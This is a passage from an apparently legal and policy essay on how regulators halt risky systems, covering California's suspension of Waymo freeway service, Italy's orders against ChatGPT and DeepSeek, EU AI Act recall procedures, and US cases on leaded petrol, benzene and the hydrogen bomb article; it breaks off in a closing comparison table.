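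These figures cannot resolve the DMV's concern because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Even a benchmark that included them would be little help in judging safety in construction zones, since an average can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed construction zone, and Waymo's cars cause injuries there at 100 times the average human rate. Their overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, which is 81% fewer than human drivers instead of 82%. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has similarly objected that aggregate safety figures can understate the importance of rare cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In April 2023, six months before its car dragged the pedestrian, Cruise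 had also reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles.

Waymo's better argument is that nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents, but eleven is too few to show that the risk was low. If each incursion had a 5% chance of severely injuring someone, there would be a 57% chance of no severe injuries in eleven incursions. Another eleven, about six weeks' worth at the autumn rate, would have a 43% chance of severely injuring at least one person. Nobody has measured the real chance per incursion, so the DMV had to make a judgement. Its finding seems reasonable, since cars at freeway speed kept entering lanes where people were working on foot.

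The safety record also matters because a halt can cause harm. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, a ban that sends passengers back to ordinary taxis could injure more people than it protects. The published comparison covers other streets, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer on freeways. The people at risk also differ, since passengers choose a Waymo and benefit from its good average safety, while road workers get nothing from the service and face the one situation it handles badly. The argument against suspending Waymo altogether would still have been strong, because a full suspension would have taken cars with a very good record off city streets over a fault that appeared on freeways.

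Good average performance should therefore limit how much of a system the regulator halts, but it should not stop the regulator from halting the faulty part. The same applies to a language model whose safeguards block nearly every dangerous request but fail against one method.

### Acting first and hearing the company later

The DMV did not have to give Waymo a hearing before issuing the order. Due process normally requires a hearing before a government takes away a licence that someone depends on for a living, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies.

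In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse refused to hand them over, and the city stopped its deliveries. The company argued that it was entitled to a hearing before the city destroyed the food, which could have stayed in cold storage in the meantime. The Court held that officials could destroy food they judged dangerous without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its losses if the food turned out to be sound. The DMV's rules offer no such compensation, which makes a prompt hearing after the order more important.

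In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer's licence for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The US Supreme Court held that the test was enough to suspend him before a hearing, given the state's interest in honest racing. But the suspension was unconstitutional because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. The law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so he could have served the whole suspension before they ruled.

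In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a state university in Pennsylvania could suspend a campus police officer without pay, and without a hearing first, after police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with a felony. The university had to act quickly, the suspension was temporary, and the charges came from an independent body, which made it less likely that the university was acting without good grounds. The justices left open whether the university had waited too long to give him a hearing after prosecutors dropped the charges.

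An agency can therefore act before hearing from the company if it has a real reason for haste and some reliable basis for its belief, and if it hears the company soon afterwards. Judge Lin accepted the same principle in the Pentagon case but found no urgency. The Waymo order fits the principle well because cars were entering work zones that week, video of the encounter with the highway patrol was circulating widely, and Waymo did not deny that the incidents had happened. The Cruise suspension also had a solid basis, but the DMV waited three weeks after the crash, which weakens any claim that it had no time to ask Cruise for a written response.

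California's hearing rules are better than the ones in *Barchi*, since the DMV has to hold a hearing within 21 days of a request. But they appear to allow another 30 days for the decision, the same period that the Court criticised in New York's rules. A company that asked for a hearing on the fifth day after an order could get its decision about eight weeks after the order. A robotaxi company can probably survive that, especially if the order covers only some of its roads. For a frontier model that earns most of its profit in a few months, eight weeks would be a large part of its commercial life.

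### Permits for other AI systems

California's permit system has published grounds for DMV action, requires companies to supply evidence, allows partial restrictions and states how a company can return to service. Federal officials lacked these provisions in June. A legislature could write similar rules for frontier models.

Other features of California's orders depend on the technology. A robotaxi company can list the roads and weather its cars can handle, and the DMV can remove one item from the list. People can ask a language model for almost anything, so a regulator would find it harder to separate dangerous uses from the rest. Driverless cars also make mistakes on public roads, where police and passers-by can film them, and a near miss gives a warning before anyone is hurt. A hacker can get a model's help in private, so the first visible sign may be the attack.

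The DMV also knows a company's cars before anything goes wrong, because it reviews the safety case and test results before the cars carry passengers. An agency that could only halt AI models after release would have to learn how a system worked during the emergency. To be as prepared as the DMV, it would need developers to submit evidence in advance, and possibly to wait for approval. Driverless car companies accept that delay as a condition of using public roads, but AI developers can release a model without state approval.

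## Italy's order against ChatGPT and the EU's power to recall models

Italy stopped a chatbot three years before the US Commerce Department did, and both relied on laws written for other purposes. On 30 March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from the country. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict or recall a model through a series of steps.

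### An emergency order based on one check

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A hosted chatbot cannot answer without processing what its users type, so such a ban shuts it down.

Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise the Garante's four findings in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for collecting the data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about real people were sometimes wrong, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

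In its order of 30 March, the Garante cited only press coverage and its own check. Its inquiry began with press reports about a bug that had occurred ten days before the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, but the order did not mention it.

One check was enough for the finding about age, since anyone could see whether the sign-up page asked for it, but it was less reliable on the other points. In March 2023, the Garante found that OpenAI gave users no information about their data. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the Garante's full inquiry later established that OpenAI did have a privacy policy. However, the policy was only in English, users could not easily read it before signing up, and it did not properly explain training.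 The initial finding was therefore roughly right but overstated.

The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under a rule for cases too urgent to convene the four-member board. The order would lapse unless the board ratified it within thirty days, and the board did so on 8 April. In a mailing-list post quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that Stanzione had not explained why the case was so urgent. ChatGPT had lacked an age check since its launch four months earlier, and OpenAI had fixed the bug on the day it appeared. Judge Lin, who required the Pentagon to give a particular reason for skipping notice, would probably have asked why the Garante could not write to OpenAI first.

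### Nine demands and a fine that did not last

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and they spoke by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands, and its board promised to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trained its models. It had to let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask users in Italy for their age. The last two demands, a plan for proper age verification and a media campaign, had later deadlines.

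ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after 29 days. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form for opting out of training.

The written list of conditions was the best feature of the Italian procedure, because OpenAI knew within two weeks what it had to do. Anthropic got no such list with the June 2026 order. But the conditions did not remove all the dangers the Garante had cited. A child could get past the new age gate by typing a false date of birth, and ChatGPT still made false statements about people. The Garante later classified this inaccuracy as a violation that was still continuing in February 2024. The halt mostly gave the Garante leverage to obtain better notices and opt-outs, which it could probably have ordered while the service stayed up.

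The Garante finished its inquiry in November 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million, which Chiara puts at 1.58% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. It also ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal basis, had not clearly explained how it used data and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 bug, which affected 440 Italian users. The company had told the Irish authority and assumed that the Irish authority would inform the Garante.

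A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge, Damiana Colla, ruled only on who had the power to decide the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). When a company processes data across the EU, the GDPR normally puts the authority in the country of its main establishment in charge. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine.

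The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. Colla rejected this distinction because European data protection authorities had agreed in a 2019 opinion that an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew whether the authority could act.

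The judgment therefore does not settle how ChatGPT affects privacy, because the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an essay described by PPC Land (2026). Colla also did not rule on the 2023 emergency order, which predated the Irish recognition. She noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when it must act urgently to protect people's rights. These measures apply only in the authority's own territory and last at most three months, but the Garante could in principle use them to halt ChatGPT in Italy again.

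### The order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante halted another chatbot, DeepSeek, this time after questioning the companies behind it. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it wrote on 28 January to the two Chinese companies that run the service. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy. On 30 January its full board ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in the country.

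The evidence was stronger than against ChatGPT, because much of it came from DeepSeek's own privacy policy. The policy was only in English and disclosed that the companies behind DeepSeek stored users' data in China. The companies also had no representative in the EU. But the Garante called the ban "definitive" at the start of its inquiry and set no conditions for DeepSeek's return.

OpenAI wanted Italian customers and negotiated, but DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it. The order against DeepSeek also covered only the service the company ran itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that month, so people in Italy could still run the model on their own machines or use a copy hosted by someone else.

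### From an expert alert to a recall

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission uses these powers mostly through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

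An outside warning can start the process. The Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, and the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for it. Under Article 90, the panel may send a reasoned alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel cannot halt anything itself. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can also begin without one.

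| Step | What the Commission needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to assess whether the provider complies with the Act | Demand documents and other information |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | A "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk after an evaluation | Request safety measures |
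| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Request that the provider limit or end the model's availability |

The standard of proof in the table rises until the last row, where it seems to drop. In the European Commission's *Article 93*, a consolidated text dated July 2026, the words "serious and substantiated concern" appear only in the clause on mitigation. Read literally, the text requires more evidence for the Commission to request a better filter than to request a recall. Judges would be unlikely to accept that reading, because a recall harms the provider more. But the wording gives the Commission an argument for acting before it has finished an evaluation.

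Although the Act uses the word "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for its measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. American courts allow a similar exception for urgent cases, as they did for the racing trainer whose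 horse tested positive.

If a company in Amazon's position now reported a flaw in a new model to the panel, the experts would have to decide whether the flaw created a risk for the EU as a whole. The AI Office could then ask the developer for its test results and try the technique itself on the model and its competitors. In June 2026, American officials dismissed Anthropic's comparison with other models within an afternoon. The European procedure would allow officials to make such a comparison, and the developer would receive the reasons for any measure in writing.

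### What applies now, and to which systems

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations they enforce. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives the same date for the panel's alerts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the Act in July. It kept the same procedure for models but changed who supervises the products built on them.

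The AI Office now has exclusive authority under the Act over most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also made the underlying model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert, this authority and its accompanying powers have also applied since 2 August. The Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system, and withdraw or recall it. Before the Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must give the company access to the file and send it preliminary findings that include the measures being considered. The Office must also publish its decision.

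The amendment's rule on reopening cases is clearer than the one Lutnick wrote for Anthropic. The AI Office may reopen a case it closed on the basis of binding commitments if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. These grounds resemble Lutnick's, but the AI Office would have to go through the procedure again before finding a breach, while Lutnick could reimpose his licence requirement at once.

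National authorities remain responsible for other AI systems, including many products and services that companies build on someone else's model. Article 79 covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights (SpringLex, 2024). If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can temporarily ban the system from its national market. It must tell the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

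A national authority that suspects a breach by ChatGPT or a similar system has to ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and the amendment sets no shorter deadline for urgent requests. OpenAI had a model that a source called "Mythos-like" less than three months after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview, so a system could be out of date before the AI Office replied. The Garante's own powers do not depend on this procedure, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, but they apply only to personal data and would be of little use against a model that helps hackers.

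The amendment also postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a national authority can rely mainly on the transparency rules and the Act's list of banned practices. From 2 December 2026, the amendment extends that list to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

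### A lawful system that is still dangerous

Article 82 lets a national authority take action against a high-risk system even though it complies with the Act. For example, software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first might pass every required test but, in service, keep ranking callers with a strong regional accent too low. The authority can order the company to remove the risk, but must first consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. The Commission then reviews whether the order was justified.

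Article 82 lets an authority order a correction even when a company has done everything the law asked. Such a power is useful because legislators cannot foresee every way that a product may fail. The FAA, for example, had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before grounding it. The order does not punish the company, though it may still look unfair. The drawback is that compliance no longer protects a company from a halt, so its main protections are the authority's reasons and the Commission's review. Article 82 probably has no practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

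Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a model's provider take mitigation measures because of a serious concern about systemic risk. The text does not require the Commission to show that the provider broke a rule.

### Proportionality

European courts ask whether a halt is proportionate. The authority must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must be able to achieve it. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least burdensome. The harm it does must also not be out of proportion to its benefits. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out this test in *Fedesa* (1990), where veterinary drug companies and others challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming.

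The challengers argued that the ban would create a black market, and that the authorities could reassure consumers with better information. The Court upheld the ban, holding that where EU lawmakers have wide discretion, judges should strike down a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The proportionality test is therefore less strict in practice than its wording suggests, at least for complicated technical decisions.

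In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a lower EU court applied this approach to uncertain evidence. The EU had banned an antibiotic from animal feed because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, ruling that officials did not have to wait for conclusive proof. It also ruled that they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk and had to explain why they departed from their experts' advice. The Commission would probably have to give a similar explanation if it recalled a model that the scientific panel considered safe.

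EU lawmakers went through the same steps when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people. They limited the ban to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Providers whose systems are not meant to make such images need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. The lawmakers argue in the preamble that these limits make the interference with free expression and business proportionate.

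The 2023 order against ChatGPT is harder to defend on this test. The Garante reasoned that the ban had to cover everyone in Italy because OpenAI could not tell children from adults. That is a fair point, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Americans for a similar reason. But a month later the Garante accepted an age gate that relied on users to declare their own age. It could have given OpenAI a week to add one and banned ChatGPT only if the company refused.

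American law does not normally require an agency to choose the least burdensome measure, though a judge applying the arbitrary-and-capricious test may fault it for ignoring an obvious alternative. Judge Lin could fault Hegseth for ignoring milder measures because the statute he used required him to consider them. A European court would have asked Lutnick's department why blocking the reported technique was not enough.

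### A staged procedure in an emergency

The main objection to the EU's approach is that a dangerous model could cause harm while officials wait for documents. The hearing alone takes two weeks unless the Commission invokes urgency, and an evaluation could take much longer. By contrast, the Garante issued its GDPR order against ChatGPT ten days after the bug, and the Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

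Whether a model should stay available while officials investigate depends on how likely it is to be dangerous and how much each mistake would cost per day. Suppose a dangerous model does €100 million of damage a day, and halting a harmless one costs €10 million a day. Halting then has the lower expected loss if the model is more than about 9% likely to be dangerous (10/110). The threshold is the same whether the investigation takes two weeks or two months, because a longer investigation multiplies both losses equally. A slow procedure is therefore no reason to leave the model running, but it makes either mistake more expensive. The case for an immediate halt is stronger if most of the damage would come in the first few days, for example because attackers would rush to use a new hacking ability before anyone blocked it.

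A temporary halt followed by the full procedure would suit a case where early evidence suggests that a model is dangerous. The urgency exception in Article 94 seems to allow this, but the Commission would have to show why it could not wait ten working days. It could also start with a narrow restriction, which is easier to justify as proportionate on early evidence, and recall the model if its own tests confirmed the danger.

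The EU's rules should also shorten investigations by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's DMV similarly gets information in advance from the safety cases that robotaxi companies submit. The AI Office needs enough experts to use the information it receives. The July amendment calls for permanent staff with in-depth technical knowledge, though their number depends on the EU budget.

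## How much proof courts asked for over leaded petrol, benzene and the hydrogen bomb article

In *Pfizer*, the EU court let officials act before they had conclusive proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. American courts set similar limits in cases about leaded petrol in 1976 and benzene in 1980. They have usually demanded much more proof when the government wants to stop a publication, as it did in 1979 when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge reviewing an order against an AI model could start from either standard, depending on whether they see the model as a product or as speech.

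### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it let them make more efficient fuel for high-compression engines. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it, and car exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Lead is poisonous in high doses, but people also absorbed it from food and old paint, so nobody could show how much harm the exhausts alone did.

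Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Additive makers and refiners sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. The full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

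The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, disagreed because a hurricane can endanger a town and then leave it unscathed. Another section of the same Act applied only to pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, so Congress knew how to require actual harm. He concluded that the EPA could act on a "significant risk of harm". Congress backed this precautionary reading in 1977 by changing "will endanger" to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

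Ethyl argued, as a fallback, that the harm at least had to be probable. Wright refused to set a fixed probability, because danger depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A small chance of great harm can therefore justify regulation, as can a large chance of lesser harm. He cited a case in which an appeals court had ordered a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, even though it was unproved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer.

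Wright followed the expected-loss rule in combining the probability of harm with its severity, but he said little about the cost of restricting a harmless product. He accepted that officials may largely disregard a sufficiently improbable disaster, as a court had ruled about the worst kind of nuclear reactor accident, and that even a harm certain to occur may be too trivial to act on. The EPA also could not rely on "hunches or wild guesses".

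Wright allowed the EPA to rely on trends, projections from imperfect data and suspected but unproven relationships. He noted that scientists usually want to be 95% sure before they call something a fact, while an ordinary civil case requires only 51%. He thought that regulators who waited for scientific certainty could often act only after the damage was done.

The EPA relied on several partial results about lead, none of which settled the matter. It had calculated how much lead people would absorb from city air, compared people living in the same area, and used two laboratory studies that accounted for the lead in volunteers' food. A survey of seven cities seemed to contradict its case. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, noted that every other federal department the EPA consulted had criticised its case, and he called the rule a "blind stab through a curtain of ignorance". The majority admitted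 that it might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate. The ruling therefore shows how little evidence a deferential court may accept. With hindsight, the EPA was right, and McGarity (2019) describes the removal of lead as a striking example of the virtues of environmental regulation.

One of Ethyl's arguments resembles Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. Ethyl wanted the EPA to consider exhaust lead in isolation, and Anthropic wanted officials to consider what its model added to other models. Several of those models had matched Fable 5's output on Amazon's examples. Wright rejected Ethyl's argument because lead from different sources accumulates in the body, so amounts from food and air that would each be safe alone may be poisonous together. Help from AI models does not accumulate in the same way. An attacker who has a working exploit from one model gains little by getting the same exploit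 from another.

The ruling is also weak support for a sudden halt. The EPA spent almost three years on the rule, asked for public comments three times and phased in a cut in lead instead of banning it. The dissenting judges still objected that the agency relied on studies it had received in the last two months, which nobody outside the agency had been able to check. For emergency suspensions of pesticides, the same court had required a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that the normal procedure would take. California's DMV uses almost the same test for an "imminent hazard".

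The Clean Air Act required the EPA to find that whatever replaced a banned additive would not be as dangerous. The agency calculated that emissions of certain hydrocarbons, some of them carcinogenic, would fall by 69% by 1980 instead of 72%. But refiners also turned to MTBE, which, as McGarity recounts, polluted groundwater across the country. Similarly, people who lose access to one AI model may switch to another with weaker safeguards. None of the provisions that Lutnick cited in June required him to consider that possibility.

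### Benzene

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets US workplace safety rules, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Factories use benzene to make solvents, detergents and many other products. High exposures cause leukaemia, but there was little evidence that exposures of 10 parts per million or below did. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers with low exposures, compared with an expected 0.2, but the three had probably also worked with other chemicals that may cause cancer.

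OSHA did not try to estimate the risk at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could meet without threatening their industry's survival. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on workplace benzene exposure by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, though no majority joined all of it. The statute allowed only standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of risk. He noted that few people consider driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though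 both carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit before it could impose a new one. Otherwise, he warned, it could impose enormous costs for little benefit by regulating thousands of substances.

Stevens said OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene posed a significant risk. He said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty or an exact figure. It could rely on reputable science that other experts disputed, and make cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers.

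OSHA had to show a risk, so it did not have to show that benzene at the old limit had ever killed anyone. It would have met the standard if it thought there was a 60% chance that exposure at that limit killed one worker in 1,000 and a 40% chance that it killed nobody.

The same test can block action against a greater danger. If OSHA thought there was a 40% chance that benzene killed one worker in ten, and a 60% chance that it killed nobody, OSHA would seem to fail the test, even though it would expect about 67 times as many deaths. It could average the two possibilities and call the result a one-in-25 risk, but the plurality did not say whether that would be acceptable. A law on AI models would face the same ambiguity, because experts often disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability. Its drafters would need to say whether officials should count that disagreement when they estimate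 the size of the risk, or only when they decide whether they have proved it.

Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that discussed the burden of proof and the odds. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had failed to carry its burden, and would also have required the costs to be reasonably related to the benefits, according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given the agency too little guidance. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. OSHA has nevertheless adopted one in a thousand as a benchmark.

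OSHA returned with new data and adopted the 1 part per million limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. AIHA's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports that by then OSHA predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at the new limit, ten times the rate in Stevens's example. Marshall's worry was justified, at least for benzene. But OSHA caused part of the delay itself by relying on a general presumption when it could have tried to estimate the risk.

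The benzene and petrol rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both allowed an agency to act on a significant risk without proof of harm. The EPA had found such a risk from lead, while OSHA had shifted the burden of proof to industry without permission from Congress. Stevens noted that Congress sometimes makes companies prove that a substance is safe. Congress could do the same for AI models, as California has for driverless cars, but an agency would have trouble doing so on its own.

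Stevens also said OSHA could act cautiously without setting a stricter limit, by requiring monitoring and medical tests at lower exposures and using the results to check its assumptions. He noted that Congress had refused to let the Labor Secretary shut down plants without a court order, even for an imminent danger.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint is an order that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close newspapers they found scandalous or defamatory. It allowed rare exceptions, such as an order against printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court refused by six votes to three to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter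 Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an order only if disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to check the technical accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb and wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March, then granted a longer injunction on 26 March, giving his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

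Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no statute clearly authorised an injunction against publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised injunctions against disclosing restricted data. He added that he could have issued the order without the Act.

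Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, which Warren described as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". But Stewart had required that the harm would "surely" result, and in his formal conclusions Warren relied on the "likelihood" of such an injury. That lowers the standard from near certainty to something like the civil standard. The harm was also not obviously immediate, because a country that read the article would still have needed years to build a bomb.

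Warren justified the order mainly by citing a "disparity of risk". A court can correct a mistaken injunction later, but wrongly refusing one might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Defenders of the Fable 5 order similarly argue that a government can lift a halt but cannot take back a capability. Warren's argument leaves out how likely the catastrophe was. Even a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a war that killed 100 million people would mean 100 expected deaths, so his worry was not frivolous. But almost any detailed article about nuclear physics or infectious disease might slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Courts ask for a high probability in speech cases partly because otherwise a severe enough imagined harm could justify any censorship.

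### Information that was already public

Morland said he had used only public sources. The government replied that he had combined scattered facts into something new, and the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren agreed with the government after reading the competing statements.

Then the defendants found that two secret reports had mistakenly been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear weapons laboratory, for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused. He held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them, and he found no proof that the injunction had become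 pointless.

The magazine lost because the evidence was inconclusive. Courts often put the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift an existing order. But in a prior restraint case the government is supposed to bear a heavy burden, and it had not shown that the information was still secret. The same problem would arise with an AI model if officials said it provided unique help and the developer said that the help was freely available elsewhere.

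The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. It did so on 17 September, the day after the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described the design. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials were considering criminal prosecutions and suspected government scientists of helping the writers. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009), Warren's opinion remains a precedent for classification decisions. As the ruling of a single trial judge, it does not bind other courts.

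The injunction delayed one magazine's hydrogen bomb article by about six months, but other people still worked out the same design, and the publicity probably encouraged them.

### When code counts as speech

Several courts have held that computer code is speech, at least to some degree. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expressive because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt hearing in court. The rules were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick later used against Fable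 5. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

The Second Circuit gave the government more leeway in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges accepted that even object code, which few people can read, is speech. But they applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did when run, not any idea it expressed. Under that test, a restriction must serve a substantial interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that barred a website from posting the program or linking to it.

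In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), a company wanted to post files for making guns on 3D printers. Two of three Fifth Circuit judges refused to let it do so while the case continued, largely because the files, once posted, would stay online forever. The State Department settled before any final ruling.

Judges have said less about the text that AI models produce. In 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She left the company free to argue the point again later.

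### A hosted service and a published file

These cases offer four standards for reviewing an order against an AI model.

| Standard | What the government must show | How sure it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | A significant risk to health | Sure enough for a court to find the conclusion rational |
| Benzene | A significant risk under the existing rules | More likely than not |
| DVD program | A real harm that the restriction would reduce | More than conjecture |
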